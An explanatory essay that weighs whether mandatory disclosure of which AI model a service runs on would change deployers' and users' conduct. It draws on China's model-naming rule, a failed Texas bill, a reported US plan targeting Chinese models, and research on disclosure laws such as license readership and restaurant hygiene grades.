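# Would mandatory model provenance disclosure change the behavior of deployers and users?

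## What would be disclosed, by whom, and how it could affect conduct

Model provenance disclosure is a public statement of which model an AI service runs on, what went into training that model, and how much computing the training took. Companies voluntarily publish only some of this information. Some governments want to make disclosure compulsory, and China already requires it for model names. Legislatures have long made sellers print calories on menus and interest rates on loan documents, in the hope that buyers will choose better or that sellers will improve products whose figures look bad. Whether disclosure would have these effects for AI models depends on who has to publish what and who acts on it.

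### The chain from developer to user

A developer is an organization that trains a model. A deployer offers or uses a service that runs on a model, and a user is a person or organization that uses the deployer's service. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but often they are separate companies and the user deals only with the deployer.

Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen to power its customer-service agent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Qwen is a family of models trained by the Chinese company Alibaba, which releases many of them as open-weight models that anyone can download, run and adapt. US-based hosting providers, rather than Alibaba, run the agent's model for Airbnb. A guest who asks the agent about a refund might not learn from the conversation who trained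 the model or who hosts it.

Chains can be longer or more complicated. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A programmer who selects Composer 2 sees its correct name, but not the name of the model it was built from. Thomson Reuters also uses Qwen, but told its own reporters that it had "substantially retrained" the model. DoorDash sends only some of the tasks in one internal system to Kimi. The term "underlying model" covers all these cases and means the model that a product or service runs on or was built from. A rule that simply required disclosure of "the model" would let these companies give quite different but true answers.

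The underlying model is the simplest thing to disclose, since a name, a version and a developer are enough. Training inputs are harder to describe. They include text, images and code, people's ratings of a model's answers, and sometimes the output of other models. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, and US officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this with American models. A deployer can add its own inputs through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in operations, energy or money. Developers use most of the training compute before release, and each question the model then answers takes additional compute.

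No one in the chain knows all of this first-hand.

| | Developer (Alibaba) | Deployer (Airbnb) | User (the guest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Knows what it released, but not who runs a downloaded copy | Knows, if its suppliers tell it | Sees the deployer's brand |
| Training inputs | Knows the original training data | Knows only what it added by fine-tuning | Depends on what others publish |
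| Compute | Knows what training took | Knows its own bill for running the model | Depends on what others publish |

A legislature that puts the whole duty on deployers will therefore get little more than model names. Airbnb cannot report what Alibaba trained Qwen on unless Alibaba discloses it. Putting the duty on developers would cover training data and compute, but it wouldn't tell an Airbnb guest which model the agent runs on, and the developer may be in a country where the legislature has little power. Existing laws reflect this division. The European Union asks developers for a training-data summary and for documentation of compute and energy use. California's AB 2013 covers datasets, though the template in *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), a guide to the statute by the law firm Weil, has an optional line for the underlying model.

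### Four routes from a published fact to changed conduct

Disclosure could most obviously matter by changing what users choose. For that to happen, users have to see the statement before deciding, understand what "Qwen" implies, care more about that than about price or convenience, and have an alternative. If disclosure works through users at all, it seems more likely to work through organizations than through individuals. A hospital or bank buying software for its staff may have several vendors and months to compare them, while a guest in the middle of a refund dispute has no other agent to turn to.

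Even if ordinary users never read disclosures, intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, rating bodies, procurement offices and litigants can act on them or pass them on. A few such readers may be enough if they have an audience or some power of their own. Congressional investigators can also fill this role. In 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI and sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They found these companies without a disclosure law. DoorDash's use of Kimi, for example, was public because its co-founder had talked about it. A mandate would also cover companies that have not volunteered this information.

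A third possibility is that companies change their choice of model before they have to disclose it. Suppose an engineering manager is choosing between Kimi and an American open-weight model of similar quality, and knows that the company's website will have to name the model in six months. The manager may well pick the American one to avoid trouble. This effect is hard to see afterwards, because the published list looks unremarkable and no user has reacted to it. To find it, a researcher would have to compare companies' choices before and after the duty began, or compare companies just inside its scope with companies just outside. Anticipation can also lead to conduct the legislature did not want. A company might lightly fine-tune a model it would rather not name and give it a new name, or buy from a vendor that does not reveal what it uses.

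The remaining route is public shame, in which officials make companies disclose a practice the officials dislike. Shame works through a company's reputation, so the public must already disapprove of the practice or be open to persuasion by officials. Nobody has to judge how well the model performs. A page on which only users of Chinese models must report themselves comes close to an accusation, while a plain list of the models a company uses does not.

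These routes depend on one another. Companies change their conduct in advance because they expect customers, journalists, investigators or the public to react. A company that publishes its list for several years and gets no reaction will probably stop worrying about it, and the early effect could then fade. A change observed in the first months after a mandate is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting effect than it looks.

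### China: a naming rule in force

China requires live AI apps to name the models they use. How the rule works makes sense only as part of the country's system of prior approval.

The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for companies, explains the two tracks. A company that offers its own generative model goes through filing. The provincial internet office passes the application to the national regulator, which publishes a filing number. A company that directly calls a model somebody else has filed, through an API (a connection by which one program uses another) or in some other way, goes through registration, which local offices handle. The system covers services for the Chinese public that have, in the rules' terms, public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization. It does not cover tools that a company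 builds only for its own staff.

The Chinese national regulator's notice of November 20, 2026 on newly filed services, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires live apps and functions to state which filed or registered service they use. They must give the model name and the filing or launch number, either in a prominent position or on the product details page. An app that runs on someone else's filed model must therefore disclose that model. The rule dates back to at least April 2025, when China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported it.

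The number of services subject to the requirement has grown fast. At the end of March 2025, the regulator listed 346 filed services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives 796 filed services and 481 registered apps or functions for the end of February 2026. By October 31, the regulator counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions. The registered apps, which hold the same position in the chain as Airbnb, almost doubled in number in eight months.

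The rule has a gap that matters for open-weight models. A company that downloads such a model, retrains it and runs it on its own machines is not calling anyone else's filed service. Under the rule's wording, the company would seem to belong on the filing track, with a model name it chooses itself. The display rule would then show users that new name, and they might not see the original.

It is harder to establish whether companies obey, because the regulator publishes counts of filings and registrations but not of the apps that display them. Individual cases show limited compliance, and the disclosures appear in the kind of document most people click past. Alibaba's app Quark has a terms page, *夸克智能服务算法及模型备案公示说明*, that gives the model's name (夸克曼, or Quarkman), its filing number and the purposes for which the app uses it. These details follow a long passage about algorithms, and Quark introduces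 them as information on "some" of the large models it uses. A reader cannot work out what the others are or which model wrote a given answer. The cybersecurity company QAX includes a model-filing notice, *模型备案提示说明*, among the documents for a threat-analysis product. In it, QAX tells customers that the product relies on a generative model and may also rely on other models and services.

Enforcement figures do not settle the question either. Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes a national campaign that began in April 2026 and targeted, among other things, failure to file or register models. In the first phase, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The total also includes products with weak safety filters, poisoned data or missing labels on AI-generated content, so readers cannot tell how many had skipped filing, or how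 many had filed but failed to display the filing number.

The campaign report also mentions that Huawei added a dedicated check of generative AI filings and labels to its app store. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), a study of the Chinese and British registers, some stores now ask for a number from China's separate algorithm register before they list a new app, and have removed non-compliant apps at the regulator's direction. This gives stores real power over deployers, because an app they refuse loses a main way of reaching customers. However, the stores check only for permission, so a deployer can swap one filed model for another and still pass. China's experience therefore gives good reason to think that deployers will move toward approved models when gatekeepers demand a registration number, but hardly any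 evidence that Chinese users choose apps by the model named in the terms.

### Texas: a naming rule that died in committee

The nearest American equivalent was a state bill. Hughes, in *S.B. No. 668*, proposed to the Texas legislature that very large companies using AI to serve people in the state should publish on their websites, or somewhere else online:

- the name of each AI model the company uses;
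- a brief description of each model's functions and purposes;
- to the best of the company's knowledge, the name of every public or private third party that has provided input on a model it has implemented;
- a description of that input;
- any changes to a model that resulted from the input.

The bill applied to companies with at least $100 billion in total revenue, counting subsidiaries, and to companies in which such a company held a stake of more than 25 percent. Walmart and Google's parent Alphabet would have qualified, but not Airbnb, which has a small fraction of that revenue. The bill covered AI systems ranging from chatbots that answer questions to those that supply information for lending, underwriting, investing or hiring decisions. People affected by a system counted as served by it even if they could not use it directly, as with a loan applicant who never saw the model.

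The bill would have been enforced through consumer law, with violations treated as deceptive trade practices. Companies would have had to give the attorney general access to the records needed to establish substantial compliance, and the attorney general could have reported findings to other officials, publicly or in confidence. The bill would also have protected anyone who reported a suspected violation in good faith. Access to records matters because an outsider often cannot tell from a chatbot's answers which model produced them.

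The clauses on third parties are less clear. Hughes exempted ordinary users who give feedback from their own experience, but otherwise left "input" undefined. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) paraphrases the clause as covering third parties "who have influenced the model", which sounds more like outside pressure on a model's answers than supplying a base model. On that reading, a company that fine-tuned Kimi and renamed it could list the new name and omit Moonshot, but it would have to list Moonshot if supplying the trained parameters counts as input. Courts or the attorney general would have had to decide, since the bill gave no agency new authority to make rules. The bill also did not require anyone to publish training data or compute.

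Texas's S.B. 668 never took effect, so it offers a detailed legislative text but no evidence about how disclosure affects conduct. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *SB 668*, the Senate passed the bill on April 24, 2025, from its calendar for local and uncontested bills. Four days later the House referred it to the committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, the last action the page lists. The bill died when the session closed without a House vote. Texas legislators were not against regulating AI as such. *Texas 89th Legislature* (Gollwitzer, 2025) reviews ten AI-related bills from the same session, including HB 149, a broad AI governance act.

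### The federal plan of November 2026

The Trump administration's idea is narrower than the Texas bill in one way and broader in another. Three people told Reuters in November 2026 that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making US companies post their use of Chinese AI models on their websites. American models would stay out of it. On the other hand, the plan would reach companies of Airbnb's size, and the people named Airbnb as an example. (Airbnb answered that it relies overwhelmingly on American models.)

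AsiaOne reported that the plan aims to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It described the approach as a "name and shame" campaign, which fits an administration otherwise opposed to regulating AI. That aim is unusual for a disclosure rule, since sponsors normally present such rules as neutral help for people making their own decisions. The plan would count as a success if use of Chinese models fell, whether or not anyone had made a better-informed decision.

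Moolenaar, one of the two committee chairs investigating the matter, welcomed the plan on somewhat different grounds. He called disclosure an important step in managing the risks of Chinese open-weight models, and said that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. His argument is about the value of the information, so it would hold even if no company felt ashamed. Shame may be hard to produce in any case, because a company on the list would be one of many. In October, the three most popular models by volume of text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, and a US government website has used an Alibaba model to let visitors search proposed federal regulations.

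Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support inside the administration or whether a formal rulemaking would follow. No text has been published, so outsiders can't tell how large a company would have to be for the rule to cover it, what the penalty for not disclosing would be, or whether a heavily retrained Qwen would still count as Chinese. That last question would determine whether Thomson Reuters, for instance, has anything to disclose.

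### Bills in Congress aimed at developers

Members of Congress have mostly focused on the companies that develop models. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, which Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced in March 2026, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set disclosure requirements for the largest AI models, in consultation with other agencies. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors did not want companies' "secret sauce", only some insight into how they train and test their models (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). In September a bipartisan group of four senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, introduced another transparency bill. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to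 disclose more*, 2026). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress sits in January 2027.

A different bill advanced in Congress that month. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes it as promoting American open-source models while publicizing the risks of Chinese ones. Such publicity could lead companies to avoid Chinese models without requiring them to disclose which models they use.

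The Airbnb guest would learn nothing about the agent from H.R. 8094, because the bill covers the companies that create the largest models. Its supporters and critics still expect it to change conduct. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backs the bill, told Bloomberg Government that transparency gives companies a reason to "race to the top" on safety and privacy. On this view, developers would behave better because they know others will look. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, thinks the bill is less about transparency than about creating "further avenues for litigation", when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already face suits over copyrighted training material. In his account, the disclosures would matter mainly because plaintiffs' lawyers would read them.

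## The view that mandated disclosure usually fails

A list of models can change conduct only if somebody reads it and acts on it, and the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that many people would. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) examines laws that require an expert party, such as a lender or a surgeon, to give a less expert one a standard set of facts before a decision. They found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding. After surveying the research on whether these laws work, they concluded that the laws regularly fail to improve people's decisions and that better drafting would not fix them.

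Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information sometimes helps people. They criticize giving everybody the same set of facts, chosen in advance by a lawmaker. They also discuss evidence against their view, such as the fall in sales of the fattiest salad dressings when nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States. They answer that tastes may already have been changing, and that people who cut down on one fatty food often eat more of another.

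### What has to go right

Lawmakers have to find a real problem, judge correctly that information would solve it, choose the right facts and describe them clearly. Companies then have to work out what the law requires, gather the facts and present them in a usable form. A vague law encourages companies that fear punishment to disclose far too much, or to use standard wording that satisfies the rule but tells the reader almost nothing.

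The reader has the most to do. A borrower must know that a loan disclosure exists, find the relevant line, understand it, remember it while comparing lenders, and weigh the interest rate against the fees and the length of the loan. Some people drop out at every step. If 70 percent of those who reached each step completed it, only about 17 percent would complete all five.

Many people don't want to make the decisions that disclosure is meant to inform. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, medical patients scored an average of 80 out of 100 for wanting information about their treatment, but only 33 for wanting to make the decision themselves. In another survey, fewer than 1 percent of patients knew the published rating of their hospital or surgeon. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't think this is foolish, because studying an unfamiliar subject for a single decision is tedious and people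 have other things to do.

### Why legislatures keep passing these laws

Mandated disclosure appeals to people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Believers in free markets like that it leaves prices and products alone, and people who care about autonomy like that it leaves the decision with the individual. It costs the government almost nothing, and companies rarely fight it hard because the alternative might be a stricter rule. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 to pass the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state the cost of credit in a standard form.

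Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain why these laws tend to grow. A new law often starts with a story about somebody who suffered because they did not know something. When a similar story appears after the law passes, legislators can conclude that the disclosure left something out and add to it. After the subprime mortgage crisis, which happened despite decades of mortgage disclosures, Congress required lenders to give borrowers a new version of the annual interest rate three days before the deal.

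The Texas model-naming bill partly fits this account, since it passed the state Senate easily but did not pass the House. The Trump administration's plan has a similar political appeal because it restricts nobody. Easy passage is therefore poor evidence that legislators have checked whether a disclosure would work, though none of this shows that either measure would fail.

### Few people open the document

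Some of the most precise measurements of whether people read disclosed terms come from software licenses, which set out what a buyer may do with a program and what the seller owes if it fails. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used January 2007 browsing records from a panel of American households that had agreed to install tracking software. Of these households, 45,091 visited the website of at least one of 66 companies that sold or gave away software online. Every company posted its license on its website but let visitors ignore it, so the researchers could record who chose to look and for how long.

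Visitors opened a license in only 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that charged for their software, or about one visit in 2,200. Many of those visitors may have wanted only a manual or a software patch, so the researchers also looked at people who had started to pay, counting all of a person's visits to one company during the month as a single case. These shoppers opened the license in 6 of 3,534 cases, or 0.17 percent. The median time on a license page was 29 seconds, while reading a typical license in full would have taken eight to ten minutes.

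Shoppers might have learned about the terms elsewhere, so Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular consumer and technology sites. In 148,552 shopping sessions, they found three people who had looked at license information on those sites.

People say they read these contracts much more often than researchers observe them doing so. In one survey that Bakos and colleagues cite, 4 percent of law students who shopped online said they generally read such contracts. In another, 60 percent of students said they read or skim at least parts of them. The gap between reported and observed reading is a good reason to be wary of any poll in which people say they would check which model a service uses.

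The opening rate in the license study is probably near the low end. The Behavioural Insights Team, which tested ways of presenting online terms for the British government, found earlier studies with rates from less than 1 percent to roughly 20 percent. Unlike with a license, a company could print a model name beside the box where the user types, so nobody would have to open anything to see it. If the law lets companies put the name on a terms page, as Quark does, users would have to open that page.

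### People who read may not be able to use the facts

In one study, people choosing a health plan saw how often each plan's members were hospitalized for pneumonia. They took a high rate as a sign that the plan approved hospital treatment generously, when it actually suggested that the plan had failed to vaccinate its members. Mortgage borrowers have similarly mistaken a "discount fee," which they would have to pay, for a discount they would receive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people make such mistakes because they interpret new facts using what they already know, and lawmakers mostly require disclosure in fields where people know little.

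Model names can lead to the same kind of mistake. An Airbnb guest who sees "Qwen" might wrongly conclude that Alibaba receives the conversation. Another guest might see a famous American name and assume the answers about refunds are right.

Keeping the disclosure short does not solve this. Before questioning suspects in custody, American police must tell them about their rights to silence and a lawyer. This Miranda warning averages 96 words, and television has made it familiar to almost everyone, yet between 78 and 96 percent of suspects waive those rights. After a 1960s protest against the military draft, FBI agents gave warnings to Yale staff and students and questioned them politely at home. All of them talked, and all regretted it after learning what waiving their rights meant legally.

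Adding facts may not help, even for experts. When the psychologist Paul Slovic asked professional horse-racing handicappers to predict races, they became more confident as he gave them more facts about the horses, but their predictions were no better with 40 facts than with 5.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested a common reply from supporters of disclosure, that companies should write more clearly. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they created a fake online survey, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, and asked respondents about risky sexual behavior. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. The versions differed in how closely they followed recommended practices such as clear headings, concrete examples and readable type.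 The researchers also tried a warning label, which Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help* describes as a short list of the least expected practices. The changes had little or no effect on how well people understood the policy, what they were willing to share or what they expected.

This is better evidence than an opinion poll, because the respondents had to decide whether to reveal embarrassing facts about themselves. However, they had already begun a survey, and people comparing two products might pay more attention. In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) concluded more broadly that simplified privacy disclosures would change neither consumers' behavior nor that of the companies collecting their data. The experiment supports the claim about consumers, but it did not measure how companies respond when they have to publish something,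 which is at least as important for AI models.

Other researchers are less pessimistic about design. The Behavioural Insights Team cites earlier work suggesting that better presentation can improve understanding, although someone can understand a notice and still make the same choice. Bubb, in *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, says the best architecture for disclosure is still "TBD". *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a standard warning box that lists terms that are both unfavorable and unexpected, with the most important first. For AI, such a rule would require a company to name its model only when the name would unpleasantly surprise customers. The administration's idea of listing only Chinese models is similar, but officials rather than customers would decide what is unwelcome.

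### Notices compete for the same attention

A disclosure that works well on its own can still fail when people receive many others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload (too much information in one disclosure) from accumulation (too many disclosures). They illustrate accumulation with an imaginary consumer, Chris, who spends a day reading every mandated disclosure he encounters, including the warning on the toaster cord, the tow-truck company's terms, several website contracts and a two-page form about his flu shot. The reading makes him miss more than half of a football game.

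Regulators can reduce overload by shortening their own forms, but they have little control over accumulation. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, gives the example of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that designed a simpler mortgage form that tested well with volunteers. A real borrower gets that form at closing along with at least 49 others, in a stack that can easily exceed a hundred pages. No single agency can thin the stack. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to common land where every legislature grazes its own animals and nobody counts the total.

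In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long an American internet user would need to read the privacy policy of every site visited in a year. The median policy on 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. They estimated that a user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. Skimming would take 154 hours, based on an online test in which people needed about six minutes to find a company's street address in its policy.

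The number of sites is the weakest part of the calculation, because McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate it to a year from traffic data that covered only weeks and months. But even half as many sites would mean more than 120 hours of reading a year. Their estimate of the national cost, $781 billion a year, is less reliable, because most of it comes from valuing each hour of reading at work at twice the average wage.

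Cookie banners and app-store privacy labels have since added to the number of disclosures people see. A one-line model name would add much less reading than a privacy policy does. At ten seconds each, reading one on all 1,462 sites would take about four hours a year. The accumulation of disclosures is therefore a stronger objection to a long training-data summary than to a model's name, provided the name appears on its own and not inside another document.

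### Could a few careful readers be enough?

Hardly anyone reads the terms, but economists have long argued that those who do can protect everyone else. When a seller cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones and has to offer everyone the same terms, it does better by offering good terms if enough careful buyers would walk away from bad ones. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied this informed-minority argument to contracts in 1979, and judges and scholars have used it to argue against regulating contracts.

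The share of shoppers who must read the terms before a seller gains by improving them depends on the seller's profit and the cost of better terms. Let *m* be the seller's profit on a sale with bad terms, and *d* the extra cost per sale of good ones. If every reader refuses bad terms and everyone else buys regardless, good terms are more profitable only when the share of readers is greater than *d*/*m*. Suppose a $100 program costs almost nothing to copy, and good terms add $20 to the cost of each sale. If 20 of 100 shoppers read the terms, the seller makes 80 sales at a profit of about $100 each with bad terms, or 100 sales at about $80 each with good ones. Both come to about $8,000, so the seller needs more than 20 readers per 100 shoppers to gain from offering good terms. If only half of the readers would refuse bad terms, it needs more than 40.

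The 20 percent in this example comes from Bakos and colleagues, who based their figure for software on what companies charged for a year of maintenance and support. They found that about 0.1 percent of shoppers opened a license, one two-hundredth of the share required. With so few readers, a seller would improve its terms only if doing so cost less than about 0.1 percent of the price.

That last condition looks hard to meet for software support but may be easy to meet for a choice of AI model. If a travel company earns $50 on a booking, and answering the guest's questions with an American model instead of a Chinese one costs an extra cent, then *d*/*m* is 0.02 percent, leaving aside the one-time expense of switching. The change would be worthwhile if one guest in 5,000 would otherwise refuse to book, and even the license study's lowest rate gives more than two readers in 5,000. The prices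 are invented, but they show that low readership alone does not rule out an effect on deployers. The harder condition to meet is that someone must give up a booking because of the model's name.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also object that if enough buyers cared about a fact, companies would already be volunteering it. People who read fine print are also unusual, and may want different things from everyone else. And companies can sometimes treat these readers differently from other customers. The cable company Comcast, for instance, let customers opt out of an arbitration clause by notifying the company, so only those who had found the clause could benefit. An AI vendor could similarly offer an American model to business clients who ask and keep a cheaper Chinese one for the rest.

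A single reader can matter more if that reader has an audience. In February 2009 a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms of use to users' disadvantage. News outlets reported this, and Facebook changed the terms again. Bakos and colleagues mention this case and say that their results do not rule out pressure through reputation. They doubt such pressure would reach hundreds of less-known software sellers, whose terms would hardly interest the press.

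Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that watchdogs can get their information without a mandate, often by testing products themselves. This argument is less convincing for AI models than for household goods. A consumer group can take a toaster apart, but it often can't learn which model a service runs on until the company volunteers the name, as DoorDash did.

### What the view predicts for a list of models

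Suppose a law made Airbnb publish a page naming Qwen as the model behind its customer-service agent. At the reading rates in the license study, between 500 and 1,700 of every million guests would open the page, and half of them would leave within about 30 seconds. Most of those who stayed would know too little about Qwen to judge how its use affected their refund or their privacy. Airbnb would see no measurable change in bookings.

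The disclosure page would probably get longer. After the first scandal involving a model that a company had correctly disclosed, legislators would ask for the version, then the fine-tuning, then the training data, until the page took as long to read as a license. Simplifying it again would make little difference.

The prediction about Airbnb is less certain. If Ben-Shahar's broader claim is right, the company would keep using Qwen because it would have lost no customers. It might switch if a journalist or a member of Congress used the page to embarrass it, or if its managers expected that to happen. The studies of licenses and privacy policies measured what readers did, so they are little help in judging how likely such a switch is.

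## The view that disclosure works when it fits how people decide

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied whether people used disclosed facts and how companies responded to disclosure rules. They examined fifteen American disclosure policies and three international ones, on subjects from school results to toxic waste. They began as skeptics and found costly failures, but also policies that clearly worked. The successful policies gave people facts they wanted, when and where they could act on them, and companies noticed how people reacted.

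### The action cycle

Suppose a county makes restaurants post a hygiene grade. A diner sees a C in a window, understands it and eats next door. The owner notices the empty tables, realizes the grade is the cause and cleans the kitchen. The next inspection brings a better grade, and diners respond to that too. Fung and colleagues call this sequence the action cycle. It can fail at any step. The diner may miss the card or have nowhere else to eat, and the owner may think the weather is keeping customers away.

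A policy can also change behavior without achieving its purpose. Nutrition labels might lead shoppers to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease. A model-naming rule could go wrong in the same way. A company might drop Qwen for an American model whose host keeps customers' conversations for longer, which would give its customers less privacy.

Users act on a fact only if it helps with something they already want and they have a real choice. A restaurant grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. The fact also has to reach them while they are deciding. A fuel-economy sticker on a new car does this, but a government database of factory pollution rarely reaches a family choosing a house. People also have to be able to understand the fact without much work. American employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals in the workplace,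 and one study that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60 percent of their contents.

Ratings make facts easier to use, but somebody has to decide what counts as good. That is easy for restaurant kitchens, because everyone wants them to be clean. It was much harder for the color-coded terrorism alerts the US government introduced in 2002. People could not tell what kind of attack an orange alert referred to or what to do about it.

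Similar conditions apply to companies. They respond when users' reactions affect something they care about, such as sales or reputation, and when they can tell what caused those reactions. A cereal maker might blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers are actually avoiding sugar. Companies must also be able to change. Carmakers could not respond quickly to poor rollover ratings because a new design often took three or four years.

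Fung and colleagues rated eight of the American policies in detail.

| Policy | Did the facts fit users' decisions? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | Yes, with help from brokers and analysts | Highly effective |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Yes | Highly effective |
| Banks' mortgage lending, by borrowers' race, income and area | Rarely for borrowers, but yes for community groups and regulators | Highly effective |
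| Nutrition labels | For some shoppers | Moderately effective |
| Factories' toxic releases | Rarely | Moderately effective |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Rarely for workers, more often for manufacturers choosing suppliers | Moderately effective |
| Heart-surgery results in New York and Pennsylvania | Rarely | Ineffective |
| Advance notice of plant closings and mass layoffs | No, because it came too late | Ineffective |

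The mortgage and toxic-release disclosure policies are the most relevant to AI models, because they had some success even though ordinary people seldom used the data. Few people looked up a bank's lending record before applying for a mortgage, but community groups, economists and regulators studied these records and found clear evidence of racial discrimination. Banks could usually ignore the resulting pressure, but they became very sensitive to it when they wanted to merge, because they then had to satisfy a federal law on lending to local communities. An AI vendor could be similarly sensitive to pressure when bidding for a government contract.

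Factories also changed their conduct without losing customers. Companies promised to cut toxic releases after bad publicity, and some chief executives said having to sign the reports made them look at their total pollution for the first time. But some of the reductions existed only on paper, because companies had changed how they estimated releases. Journalists also ranked the "worst" polluters by the weight of their releases, although a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

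These ratings are useful for comparison but do not prove the theory, because Fung and colleagues judged both how well each policy fitted people's decisions and how well it worked, and they rated only eight cases. Their best example also depended heavily on one study of Los Angeles, part of which was later challenged.

### Why good sellers may not disclose unasked

Ben-Shahar and Schneider objected that companies would already volunteer any fact that buyers cared about. Economists call the formal version of this argument unraveling and trace it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

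Five hypothetical lunch counters look identical from the street. If diners knew how clean each kitchen was, they would pay $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for a meal. When nobody posts proof of cleanliness, diners pay the average, $6, so the owners of the $10 and $8 counters can earn more by posting it. Diners will then pay only $4 at the other three, the average of what those meals are worth, so the $6 owner posts too. The average for the last two is $3, so the $4 owner also posts. Diners can now identify the $2 counter because it is the only one without posted proof, and they would learn nothing new from a mandate.

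The argument assumes that proof is free. Suppose it costs the owner $1.50 a meal. The owners of the best three counters still gain by posting, but the $4 owner would gain only $1, so that owner stays silent. Customers then cannot tell the two dirtiest kitchens apart.

It also assumes that diners notice a missing grade and suspect the worst. Maricopa County, Arizona, tested this in 2011, when it let restaurants choose whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that restaurants agreed to posting after only 58 percent of inspections. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as the theory predicts. But among restaurants with an A, the better ones disclosed less often. Bederson and colleagues think that some of the best restaurants stayed silent to suggest that they didn't need to boast.

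Unraveling looks even less likely for model names. Few services name their underlying model, so a traveler using Airbnb has no reason to find the omission suspicious. Buyers also disagree about which models are worst. One may refuse anything from China, while another wants the cheapest model that does the job. A vendor running a famous American model may advertise it, but many vendors with equally good models don't name theirs, so a buyer can infer very little from the omission. A mandate could therefore reveal facts that vendors wouldn't disclose under competition alone, though people might not use them.

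### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put inspection results in restaurant windows. From January 16, 1998, inspectors issued a card after each visit, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score.

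Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with tax records of restaurants' revenue and with hospital admissions across California. The law arrived suddenly, and inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants received cards before others. Cities within the county also made posting compulsory on different dates. These differences in timing let them separate the effect of the cards from other changes in the restaurant trade.

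The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but much of the increase came from changes in how inspectors calculated scores. After adjusting for these changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or about 5 percent. Revenue gives clearer evidence that diners were reacting. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its score did. With compulsory cards, restaurants with an A earned 5.7 percent more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose by only 0.7 percent for restaurants with a B and fell by about 1 percent for those with a C.

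Scores probably improved partly because inspectors were lenient. After the cards were introduced, a striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. This could be because owners had no commercial reason to aim higher, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

In cities that had not yet made posting compulsory, scores rose almost as much, by 3.25 points. This could be a sign of unraveling, but owners may have expected posting to become compulsory soon. Revenue at A-grade restaurants rose less there, by 3.3 percent, and restaurants with a B or C did not do clearly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners had heard posting was compulsory and assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection, so an owner could hide a B without making them suspicious.

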